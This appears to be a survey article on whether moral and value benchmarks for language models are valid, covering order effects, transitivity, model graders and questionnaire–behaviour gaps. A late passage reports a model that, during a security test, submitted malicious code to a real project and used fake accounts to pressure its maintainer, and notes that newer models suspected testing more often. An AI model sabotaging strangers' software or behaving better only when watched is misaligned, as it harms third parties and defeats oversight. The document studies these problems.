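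Huang and colleagues addressed this problem by subtracting the average of all the models' judgments of each story from each model's own judgment. The median correlation between free sentences and lettered statements then fell from 0.92 to 0.49, and in some combinations of model and language it was close to zero. Something specific to each model remained. The most similar set of lettered answers came from the same model in another language in 39 of 48 cases, compared with about 5 expected by chance. With free sentences, this happened in only 15. The methods are therefore better at showing which acts models in general condemn than at showing how one model's views differ from another's.

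Huang measured only one construct, the preference for cost–benefit reasoning over rules. The methods would also all agree if the scores actually reflected how popular each course is with the public, and in the typical configuration θ did correlate at about 0.70 with the share of people who chose the cost–benefit course. To rule out such alternatives, researchers would need the discriminant evidence that a multitrait-multimethod design provides, for example by measuring loyalty with the same methods. The follow-up with 105 stories does not provide this evidence, because it places every story on a single scale of approval.

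All of these methods also collect statements about vignettes. The dilemmas come from published research, so a model may have learned an opinion about them in training and expressed it equally well as a number, a letter or a sentence. Each trial was a single question to a model without tools, and no model could carry out the action it endorsed.

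## Can a model become more consistent without judging better?

If the order of the options can change a model's moral verdict, an obvious remedy is to train the model until order stops mattering. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports an attempt to improve a model's moral judgment by teaching it to argue better. After training, Google's small Gemma-4 4B model changed its verdict with the order of the options less than half as often as before, but its other moral scores hardly improved or got worse.

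### Rewarding good arguments

A larger Gemma model found 185 dilemmas in *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. It translated each one into logical formulas for the situation and two competing duties. A logic solver then checked whether a person in that situation could fulfill either duty but not both. For example, a man with no money and a starving nephew cannot both steal bread for the child and obey the law. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues posed each of the 156 dilemmas that passed under five ethical frameworks (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), which produced 780 prompts.

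The solver could confirm that two duties conflicted but could not determine which should win, so the training gave the model no signal about which verdicts were right. The reward came from a tournament in which the model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then judged all 28 possible pairs in both orders. If reversing the order changed its preference, the comparison counted as a tie, so that an argument could not earn a reward just for coming first.

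A statistical model turned the results into a strength s for each argument. The probability that argument i beats argument j is

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + ν × e^(s_j))

where ν is greater than 1, to leave room for ties. If ν were 1.5, two equally strong arguments would each win 40% of the time and tie in the remaining 20%. The researchers subtracted a penalty for above-average length, and training then made the model more likely to write arguments that beat the average of the other seven.

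The model was a reasonable judge of arguments. Before training, it compared 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people. When it chose the same argument in both orders, it matched the human preference 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time on the pairs where that preference was strongest.

### What the training changed

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on existing benchmarks. They measured the effect of option order on 680 ambiguous dilemmas from a benchmark called MoralChoice. Two other scores come from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. One is how often the model sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict, and the other is how often its advice accepts the user's framing of the problem. The last score is the share of classical fables for which the model picks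 the right moral from five options. All figures are percentages:

| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, four chosen examples | Untrained, four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts flipped by option order | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Siding with both narrators | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 | 48.8 |
| Accepting the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 | 81.4 |
| Right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | – | – |

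Training also made the model sound more decisive. It wrote "must" and "should" more often, and the share of indirect advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%.

The model's new consistency did not extend to its judging. When the trained model compared the human-written arguments, reversing their order changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. Training had rewarded good arguments but not good judging, and the rule about ties only kept inconsistent judging from distorting the reward.

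The last two columns of the table show the results of putting four worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model. Even random examples reduced order flips more than training did. But they led the model to call 103 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, compared with 5 without examples and 32 with chosen ones.

The examples chosen for the dilemmas targeted changes in framing, while those chosen for the advice posts targeted sycophancy. The 2.1% and the 29.0% therefore come from different prompts, and do not show that one prompt made the model both more consistent and more credulous. The two ELEPHANT scores do come from the same prompt, under which the model sided with both narrators much less often but accepted the user's framing much more often.

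### Do the other scores measure validity?

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that consistency is not validity. They use order flips to measure consistency and the other three scores to measure validity, so their conclusion depends on how well those three scores measure validity.

The score for siding with the narrator is another measure of consistency. Cheng and colleagues took forum posts whose narrators the community had judged not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. The score is the share of pairs in which a model tells both narrators that they are not at fault. A model that always excused the wrongdoer and blamed the victim would get a perfect score of zero, and so would a model that blamed everyone. The score fell only from 45.3% to 44.0%, so this kind of consistency hardly improved, while another kind improved a lot.

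*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang's five-week course project, found that 52% of the retold stories had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points. If a retelling leaves out what the wrongdoer did, a model can excuse both narrators without contradicting itself.

The framing score depends heavily on which model assigns it. Cheng and colleagues checked their scorer, GPT-4o, against three human annotators, and it agreed with the majority at least 83% of the time. The training experiment used other scorers that nobody had checked in this way. The small Gemma model scored its own replies, and its scores showed acceptance of the user's framing rising from 5.2% to 7.5%. A larger Gemma model's scores for the same replies showed a rise from 54.3% to 58.6%. On individual replies, the two scorers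 agreed little more often than chance (kappa was below 0.1). The increase is fairly credible because it appeared in both sets of scores, but the actual level of acceptance is unknown.

Even a perfectly accurate framing score would not show that the model had made a mistake, since users sometimes frame their problems correctly. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Luna answer 50 ELEPHANT prompts in six styles. They told it to reach the conclusion that the evidence supported in five of the styles and to flatter the user in the sixth. ELEPHANT's framing scorer flagged 70% to 96% of the well-founded replies, depending on the style, and 96% of the flattering ones. It did much better when two replies differed only in their conclusions, flagging 10% of the well-founded ones and 88% of the others. The scorer also flagged 64.6% of human replies to posts whose narrators the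 community had blamed, according to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026).

Of the three scores, only the one for fables is based on an answer key. Its drop of 3.1 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8) is probably real, but finding the moral of a fable is largely a matter of interpreting the story. A reader can see that a story recommends obedience without agreeing that people should obey. Part of the drop also occurred because the main version of the training did not directly adjust the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. A version that did recovered 2.1 points.

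The experiment used one small model and trained each version once, so the intervals don't include the variation between training runs. Two alternative versions, one of which replaced the novels with synthetic dilemmas, had order flip rates within about a percentage point of the main version's, but both sided with the narrators more often than the main version did.

The experiment therefore shows that consistency under reordering can improve a great deal while other scores stay the same or get worse. A fall in order flips alone is not enough to show that a model's moral judgment improved. Showing that this model's judgment did not improve would require better measures of judgment. The experiment also does not show that becoming more consistent made the other scores worse. Because the model answered at a temperature of 0.7, part of the drop in order flips may have come from its answers becoming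 less random rather than less sensitive to order.

### Why good judgment still needs consistency

Consistency is relevant to moral judgment because inconsistency can reveal an error even when nobody has an answer key. If a model condemns a lie in one conversation and excuses the identical lie in the next, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, whichever moral theory is true.

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) argue that the main ethical traditions all presuppose consistency. Deontologists ask people to apply their principles impartially, consequentialists need a stable order of preferences, and virtue ethicists value integrity of character. Nokhiz and colleagues asked three small open-weight models three questions about each scenario within a single tradition, then translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. The share of contradictory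 pairs ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the scenario and the tradition. The three questions raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences between answers may have been reasonable.

Stability and coherence are separate requirements. A model is stable if it answers the same question the same way when only irrelevant details change, such as the order of the options. It is coherent if its answers to different questions fit together. For example, if it judges act A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C. Without this property, called transitivity, the model's judgments can't be used to rank acts from worst to least bad.

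### Can models rank wrongs?

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested transitivity in GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, with reasoning switched off. It used seven one-sentence situations, each violating a different principle: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. For each of the 21 possible pairs, a model had to choose the morally worse situation. The researchers did this for six groups of situations, ranging from more to less severe, and presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in total. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from each model, so sampling noise could not affect the results.

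They applied three tests to each set:

| Test | What it requires | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One ranking fits every pair, and the model follows it with a probability of at least 50% | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty | The same, with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| Random utility | The probabilities could come from a mixture of several rankings | 13 of 60 |

The random utility test allows a model to be of several minds, but each of them must be coherent. Write P(x,y) for the probability that the model judges x worse than y. For any three situations, a mixture of rankings must satisfy

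P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

Suppose a model always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, but chooses between x and z at random. The left side is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the model fails. Every ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z, so no mixture of such rankings could choose z over x. The same choices pass the weak utility test, since none of the three probabilities falls below 50%.

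These results are less bad than they may look. Only 5,040 (0.24%) of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of choices among seven situations are transitive, so a model choosing at random would almost never pass the weak test. The tests are also strict, because a set fails if it contains a single cycle among three situations, and a shift in one probability from 0.51 to 0.49 can create a cycle. GPT-5.2 passed the weak test in 10 of its 12 sets and the high certainty test in 6.

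Stability was a bigger problem, because reversing the order of the situations changed the ranking, or how the choices violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some changes were tiny, such as GPT-5.2 swapping two neighboring situations in the most severe group. Others were very large, and Grok's choices in the same group show that a coherent ranking can still be a bad one.

With the pairs in reversed order, Grok's choices passed all three transitivity tests. The resulting ranking of seven wrongs rated a US ambassador's joke about the stupidity of Americans as the worst. A boy setting traps to kill stray cats came second to last, and a man who prevents his wife from leaving home or seeing other people was rated least wrong. Transitivity tests cannot detect any problem with this ranking. With the pairs in their original order, Grok ranked the husband's behavior worst and the joke least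 wrong, and those choices also passed the weak test.

Position bias can make a model's choices coherent. Suppose a tester orders the options in every pair according to one fixed list. A model that always picks the first option will reproduce that list as a perfectly transitive ranking, and swapping the options in every pair will reverse the ranking. A strong bias of this kind would produce a near-complete reversal like Grok's.

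A model can also be stable without being coherent. With the options in either order, GPT-5.2's choices in the second group formed a cycle among the same three situations: a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general vowing never to buy American products. A test that only reversed the options would not have revealed this cycle.

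Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 sets of choices. Four of the five models then passed the weak and random utility tests, and all four ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least wrong. Gemini passed the random utility test on its averages although it had failed on every individual set. Wasson and colleagues therefore warn that averaging can create a moral hierarchy that the individual choices don't contain. This is a good reason not to average over different situations before testing for coherence, but averaging over the two orders is a standard way to cancel position bias. The published averages do both. The shared hierarchy may also have a simpler explanation, because human raters had judged the physical harms more severe than the disloyal acts in every group.

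Wasson and colleagues regard transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for moral competence, which they distinguish from merely giving acceptable answers. Their results apply to immediate answers, and models that reason first may do better.

### Repeatable grades can be wrong

Consistency can also mislead researchers about models that grade other models' free-text answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as graders and collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. Qwen 3 8B reproduced its own grades almost perfectly, with a retest reliability of 0.992, which is unsurprising because the graders ran at temperature 0. It also had the strongest position bias. Each pair of answers appeared in both orders, so an unbiased grader would have chosen each position half the time, but Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench,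 a benchmark with objectively correct answers, its kappa was only 0.29, the third lowest.

Removing position bias would not be enough to make a grader accurate. GPT-5.4-mini had almost none (0.013, where 0 means no bias and 0.5 is the maximum) but reached a kappa of only 0.37 on JudgeBench. The larger GPT-5.4 had more position bias (0.083) but a higher kappa of 0.61. Success on one benchmark was also a poor predictor of success on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench.

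None of the three benchmarks is specifically about morality, and the graders had their reasoning switched off, so these numbers don't apply directly to moral tests. But a grader of moral essays could also be consistent without judging well, for example by rewarding warm language every time, whatever the essays conclude.

It is better to check a grader with pairs of answers that differ only in the quality it is supposed to measure than to have it grade the same answers twice. Pulipaka and colleagues did this with 50 pairs of equally warm replies, one reaching a well-founded conclusion and the other simply agreeing with the user. ELEPHANT's validation scorer, which checks for acknowledgment of the user's feelings, flagged both replies as sycophantic in 48 pairs. The grader they built for their own benchmark distinguished the two replies in 48 pairs.

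Using the same grader before and after training does not solve the problem either, because the grader's bias cancels out only if training does not change the trait it is biased toward. In the experiment with the novels, the model's style changed substantially, and a grader biased toward confident prose could have scored the new style as better moral reasoning.

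## Do scores on moral questionnaires predict what a model does?

Jung and colleagues tested whether questionnaires on morality and two kinds of prejudice predict the advice a model gives. Their study appeared in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. If a 30-item questionnaire could predict a model's advice, it would save a lot of work for a company choosing a model for its counseling product.

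The 17 models ranged from Gemma 3 1B, which is small enough to run on a phone, to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each answered three questionnaires written for people: the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory and the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale. The sexism inventory has 11 statements of hostile sexism, such as "Women are too easily offended", and 11 of benevolent sexism, such as "Women should be cherished and protected by men". The racism scale has eight questions, including whether Black people would be as well off as white people if they tried harder.

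For each questionnaire, the researchers chose one task that people might really give a chatbot:

- For sexism, the models wrote 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph, with the same ages and occupations. The score compares how often stereotypically male and female words appear in the two sets.
- For racism, a user who is either white or Black asks where to live in one of ten American cities, and the model picks five neighborhoods from a list of 20. The score is the difference in the neighborhoods' prosperity, based on census data such as income and unemployment.
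- For morality, the models gave free-text advice on 227 dilemmas, each linked to one moral foundation. The score is the share of dilemmas in which the advice upholds that foundation.

### How stable were the questionnaire answers?

Jung and colleagues made three changes that should not affect the answers. They rephrased the items, reversed the order of the answer options, and replaced the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark. Averaged over the 17 models, these shares of answers stayed the same:

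| Change | Sexism | Racism | Moral foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items rephrased | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Options reversed | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Punctuation changed | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Rephrasing and reversal changed about equally many answers, but Jung and colleagues consider only the reversal a serious weakness. They compared the models' consistency under rephrasing with that of their human participants, who were not fully consistent either. Reversing the options has little or no effect on people, but it changed most of some models' answers. On the sexism questionnaire, Llama 3.1 8B kept 27% of its answers after the reversal and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19%. On the racism scale, Gemma 3 1B kept all its answers when the punctuation changed and none when the options were reversed, as one would expect if it chose options by their position.

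Some of the changes in answers are sampling noise, because the models ran at their default temperatures. The punctuation test gives a rough estimate of how much. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 67% of its answers on the moral questionnaire after the punctuation changed and 62% after the order of the options was reversed, so the order probably explains only a small part of its inconsistency.

### The questionnaires agreed with one another

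Studies of people suggest that, across the three questionnaires, sexism should rise with racism, benevolent sexism should rise with respect for authority, and hostile sexism should fall as concern for fairness rises. The models' scores showed all three relationships, with rank correlations of 0.47, 0.43 and −0.37. Jung and colleagues count this as convergent validity.

These correlations are uncertain because they come from only 17 models. The 95% confidence interval for each one includes zero. The interval for the largest, 0.47, runs from about −0.01 to 0.78.

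All three questionnaires also use the same method, a fixed set of graded options, so a shared answering style could produce correlations between the different constructs they measure. Suppose one model strongly agrees with every item and another strongly disagrees with every item. On scales from 0 to 5, the first scores 5 for authority and 3.64 for benevolent sexism, while the second scores 0 and 1.36. The gap is smaller for benevolent sexism because three of its 11 items are scored in reverse. The model with the higher authority score still has the higher benevolent sexism score, even though neither model's answers depend on what the items say.

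Indiscriminate agreement cannot explain the negative correlation between fairness and hostile sexism, because it would push both scores up. A tendency to give socially approved answers could explain all three correlations, because it would lead a model to endorse fairness, reject sexism and racism, and endorse obedience only weakly. In an interview with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the researcher Salecha says that biases in models' survey responses may make such surveys a poor way to evaluate the models.

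### Behavior did not follow the scores

For all the constructs, including the five moral foundations, the correlation between the questionnaire and the task was either weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism, the correlations were moderately to strongly negative, so the models that looked least prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to be the most prejudiced in the task. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, likewise found that models can pass explicit tests of social bias and still have implicit biases.

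Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women or Black people triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. Model size may also contribute. The four Qwen 2.5 models, from smallest to largest, favored white users by 0.86, 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21 points on the prosperity index. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model tested, scored 0.01. A model is unlikely to steer white users toward the rich parts of Chicago if it can't identify them. Larger models may have learned more about neighborhoods and also about which questionnaire answers people approve of, and that alone would make the correlation negative.

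The letters have a more mundane problem. The list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". "Her achievements" in a letter for Kelly therefore counts as feminine language, while "his achievements" in a letter for Joseph counts as nothing. All 16 models in this comparison scored above 1, the neutral value, and grammar must account for some of that. (The seventeenth, Centaur, did not follow the instructions for the tasks well enough to be included.)

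For the moral advice, one possible excuse for the questionnaire is that the advice scores were too noisy to predict. The published scores allow a rough check. Each model's score is an average of five runs, so if s_b² is the variance of these averages between models and s_w² is the typical variance between runs of the same model, then

reliability ≈ 1 − (s_w² / 5) / s_b²

| Foundation | Dilemmas | Lowest and highest model | Approximate reliability |
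|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 60 | 0.23–0.34 | 0.85 |
| Purity | 44 | 0.39–0.57 | 0.81 |
| Fairness | 43 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.75 |
| Loyalty | 43 | 0.32–0.46 | 0.75 |
| Care | 37 | 0.44–0.64 | 0.88 |

Strong correlations would therefore still have been possible despite the noise between runs. However, this calculation doesn't show whether the models would rank the same way on other dilemmas. The advice of the most and least fair models differed by a net total of only about five dilemmas out of 43, and the gap for the other foundations was six to eight, so a new set of dilemmas could easily change the order. The scoring adds more uncertainty, because GPT-4o's classification of the advice matched the human label for 88 of 100 answers.

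The advice scores may also not measure the foundations. In one care dilemma, a dog that has always been gentle bites a child, and advice to keep the dog alive is scored as going against care, even though one of the questionnaire's care items condemns hurting a defenseless animal. In a purity dilemma, advice to confront a friend about her body odor is scored as upholding purity, but the questionnaire asks about chastity, disgust and what God would approve of. A model could strongly endorse chastity on the questionnaire and still advise leaving the friend alone because that would be kinder.

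Jung and colleagues' study gives no reason to trust the moral questionnaire as a predictor of a model's advice, but it doesn't rule out a moderate relationship. With 16 models, an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.50 to 0.50. The researchers also note that they tried only one task for each construct.

### A questionnaire written for language models

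Perhaps the questionnaires failed because they ask about things that mean little for a chatbot, such as pride in its country's history. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this explanation by writing 300 new items about ways chatbots are known to differ in behavior, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers each answered every item 30 times.

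Contreras then looked for groups of items that rose and fell together, and found five factors:

- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment)
- guardedness (caution, and refusal of ambiguous requests)
- boldness (original and confident opinions)
- verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help)

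The questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha is at least 0.93 for every factor, and Contreras found the same five factors when analyzing each half of the data separately.

To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that invited these behaviors without demanding them, and collected five replies to each from every model. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 replies, and three language models rated all of them. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

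| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model ratings | Human and model ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The last column makes this study more informative than most. Unreliable measurement limits correlations, so the human ratings could have correlated with self-report at no more than 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor. The average correlation was far lower, at 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18).

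The models' self-descriptions failed most clearly on guardedness. People's ratings were most reliable for this factor and agreed best with the ratings made by models, so the models do differ in how cautious they appear. Their self-descriptions did not predict these differences. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above.

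Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the maximum possible given the human ratings, although the interval, from −0.18 to 0.70, includes zero. The models' descriptions of their verbosity hardly predicted how many words they wrote (0.12), but were somewhat better at predicting how often they offered unrequested help (0.35).

For responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. Controlling for the length and formatting of the replies did not remove the agreement between self-report and the model raters. The difference between the two correlations was just significant (p = 0.04) in a single test with no correction for the other comparisons, so it needs replication. If the difference holds, a researcher who used only model raters would conclude that the questionnaire works, despite the weak correlation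 with people's ratings.

None of these factors is a moral foundation, so Contreras provides no direct evidence about care or loyalty. The study does give reason to doubt that choosing better constructs would be enough to make a model's self-description accurate. Contreras suggests that training a model to be an assistant also teaches it to describe itself coherently, but doesn't make its behavior match that description.

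### Asking about the same thing twice

A general attitude and specific advice can also disagree because they are about different things, as with purity and body odor. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* by deriving each situation from a questionnaire statement. They used four traits: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness.

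The researchers first rewrote the questionnaire statements to be about giving advice. For example, a statement about putting yourself in other people's shoes when upset became one about recommending that to users. The original wording would be ambiguous for a model giving advice, which could put itself in the shoes of either the user or the user's friend. The researchers then turned each of the 155 usable statements into 16 scenarios with two possible actions, one consistent with the statement and one against it. Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 were kept.

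The 25 models answered in their own words and were told to commit to one course of action. A judge model then matched each answer to one of the two actions. This is much easier than rating responsiveness, and the judge was right in all 100 cases the researchers checked by hand.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models' self-reports predicted their advice poorly, even with such closely matched content. For example, models frequently agreed that one should think before acting and then recommended the impulsive action. This is a stronger result than a mismatch between two loosely related tests. Such a recommendation doesn't always contradict the self-report, however, because someone who believes in thinking before acting can consistently tell a friend to accept a job offer that expires in an hour.

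The study also suggests why any questionnaire would struggle to predict differences between models. When the ten people who judged a scenario were evenly divided, a single model asked repeatedly still favored the same action more than 90% of the time on average. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. If nearly all models give the same advice, a questionnaire score has little variation to explain. A low correlation across models then shows that the questionnaire can't help a buyer choose between them, but it doesn't necessarily show that each model's description of itself is false.

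### The size of the gap depends on how researchers ask

Different kinds of self-report can rank models differently. In addition to the 240 statements rated on a scale of agreement, Contreras included 60 scenarios with four possible responses each. Both kinds of item covered the same behaviors, and in both the model reported what it would do, but the two rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Researchers therefore have to specify the kind of self-report before asking whether it predicts behavior. Contreras cites earlier work in which short vignettes narrowed the gap between self-report and behavior but did not close it.

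The behavioral side of the comparison has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) studies altruism in 24 models by comparing their self-reports with their choices. Many economic games let a player split the money evenly and avoid taking a side, so this study forces a choice between two options. Taubenfeld and colleagues also prohibit hedging. Both decisions make the results easier to score, but they force a model that would normally hedge to state a preference that its users might never see. A questionnaire might predict the forced choice but not behavior in ordinary conversations, or the reverse.

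*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* also adapts the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. Language models have no meaningful reaction times, so the adapted version records whether a model sorts positive words under "other-interest" and negative words under "self-interest". The paper cautions that the score reflects explicit associations between words rather than unconscious attitudes. A test adapted for models can therefore measure something different from the original, even if it has the same name.

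### When do questionnaires predict behavior?

The most favorable results come from models playing characters. Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models a personality test, with randomly chosen descriptions of people in the prompt. Jung and colleagues report that the test was highly reliable and valid for eight of the models.

This is compatible with the failures above. A prompt that describes a shy person influences both the questionnaire answers and anything else the model writes in that role, so the two will tend to agree. That agreement is useful evidence for a video game studio that wants consistent characters. But agreement across shy and outgoing characters is very little help to the counseling company, which will give its model one standing set of instructions and wants to know whether that model differs from a competitor's under the same instructions.

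The result for verbosity suggests that a model's self-descriptions are also more accurate when the trait is easy to see and carries little moral weight, as with offering further help. People, too, describe themselves most accurately on such traits. Moral questionnaires, however, ask about traits that carry a great deal of moral weight. Visibility alone is not enough for accuracy, since guardedness was also easy for observers to see.

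### Do the questionnaires keep their structure?

Reporting five scores for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire assumes that its items fall into five groups. Factor analysis tests this assumption by looking for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations between items. If the three foundations that American conservatives tend to stress (loyalty, authority and purity) formed one dimension in models and the other two foundations formed none, reporting five separate scores would be misleading.

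*Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) found a similar result with a different test, a set of 116 short descriptions of moral violations. Loyalty, authority and purity scores correlated across models, as the theory predicts, but care and fairness scores were not strongly correlated. The paper still concludes that moral foundations are useful for describing language models' biases. Most models scored higher on care and fairness than a representative sample of Americans did, and lower on the other three. That comparison of averages can be informative even if the foundations are not five separate dimensions in models.

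Results for other questionnaires are worse. Jung and colleagues describe two studies in which factor analyses of personality tests produced arbitrary factors that did not match the human ones, and a third with similarly poor results for a test of values. In the May 2026 analysis by Plisiecki and colleagues, one dimension accounted for almost half of the variance in 45 questionnaires, which may explain these results. If models differ mostly in how readily they endorse statements about feelings, that tendency will affect their scores on every subscale, whatever trait the subscale is named for.

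Newly written items may still lack a clean factor structure. Contreras's questionnaire scored 0.53 under a strict factor model and 0.65 under a more flexible one on the comparative fit index, a common measure of how well a factor model reproduces the data. Researchers usually want at least 0.90. Contreras argues that broad personality questionnaires often fit poorly and that it matters more that the same factors reappear in different parts of the data. Their reappearance shows that the pattern is stable, but five scores may still summarize it poorly.

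All these analyses need a sample, so they depend on what counts as one respondent. Jung and colleagues treat each model as one individual and run no factor analysis, for the same reason that they omit Cronbach's alpha. Contreras also treats models as individuals but keeps the repeated runs, weighting them so that each model counts once. Serapio-García and colleagues instead create many respondents from each model by having it play different characters.

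Two moral questionnaire scores can be positively correlated across models but negatively correlated across the personas that one model plays. If some models agree with almost everything and others with almost nothing, scores for care and authority will rise together across models. But if a single model plays a range of American liberals and conservatives, it will probably give the liberals high care scores and the conservatives high authority scores, so the correlation within that model will be negative. Both correlations would be correct, but only the first is evidence of how models differ from one another. The second mostly shows that the model can reproduce what liberals and conservatives tend to say.

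### Items validated on people

*Value Portrait*, a 2025 benchmark of language models' values, tries to improve the test items. Each item pairs a realistic request for help or advice with a possible response. The researchers asked people how similar each response was to their own thoughts and measured those people's values with an established questionnaire. If people who value tradition tend to identify with a response, that item is used to measure tradition. A model then rates the same responses, and its ratings on the tradition items determine its tradition score.

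This procedure has advantages over having a few annotators guess which value a response expresses, because the link between each item and its value comes from data and the requests resemble what users write.

But the link was found in people. Someone may like the advice to attend a family dinner because of an upbringing that also taught them to value tradition. A model has no such upbringing, and may rate the advice highly because it is polite or resembles answers that its training rewarded. Its ratings of the tradition items might then be unrelated to one another, or to the advice it gives. Validation on people makes these items better candidates for a test of models, but researchers still have to compare models' scores with what the models do.

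### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

A case from October 2026 shows how far a model's actions can diverge from its answers when the stakes are higher than in a reference letter. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted.

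When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. Asked about the attack separately, it often described attacking as harmful, so it would probably have given a reassuring answer to a questionnaire item on whether one may sabotage a stranger's software. The case shows that a model can have the relevant moral knowledge without acting on it. Because it concerns one model in one scenario, it can't show whether models that condemn such attacks more strongly carry them out less often.

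Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. This suspicion threatens validity because a model that behaves better when it expects to be watched will get a score that doesn't apply to its ordinary use. The newer models could be safer, better at recognizing tests, or both. Behavioral tests and questionnaires both have this problem, but questionnaires are usually easier to recognize as tests.

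## How does a multitrait-multimethod design test a value benchmark?

Huang's experiments measured one preference with several answer formats, and Jung and colleagues' three questionnaires measured several attitudes with one format. Campbell and Fiske regarded each kind of study as only part of the evidence a test needs. If two formats agree about one value, both may be measuring something broader, such as a model's skill at finding the approved answer. If two values correlate on one questionnaire, the questionnaire itself may be the cause. A multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) design measures every value with every method, so researchers can compare how strongly scores correlate when they share a value and when they share a method.

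One of Campbell and Fiske's examples shows how part of a multitrait-multimethod matrix can mislead when read alone. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes toward fathers correlated at 0.64 with attitudes toward bosses and at 0.65 with attitudes toward peers. Because peers have no authority, the 0.64 correlation is weak evidence of a general attitude toward authority. The researchers also measured these attitudes with a checklist of descriptive traits, and the interview and checklist measures of attitudes toward bosses correlated at −0.10.

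### Nine scores and four kinds of correlation

Suppose the developers of a value benchmark want separate scores for care, fairness and authority. They measure each value in three ways, shown here for authority:

- **Likert items.** The model rates its agreement with statements such as "Employees should follow a manager's instructions even when they disagree."
- **Forced-choice vignettes.** An employee can follow a manager's instruction or save an hour by ignoring it, and the model picks one.
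- **Coded free-text advice.** A user asks what to do about a similar instruction. The model replies in its own words, and coders rate how much weight the advice gives to the manager's authority.

Each model gets nine scores. The developers then correlate every score with every other across all the models, which gives 36 correlations, and estimate the reliability of each score:

| Entry in the matrix | Example | Number |
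|---|---|---|
| Same value, same method (reliability) | Care items and reworded care items | 9 |
| Same value, different method | Care items and care vignettes | 9 |
| Different value, same method | Care items and authority items | 9 |
| Different value, different method | Care items and authority vignettes | 18 |

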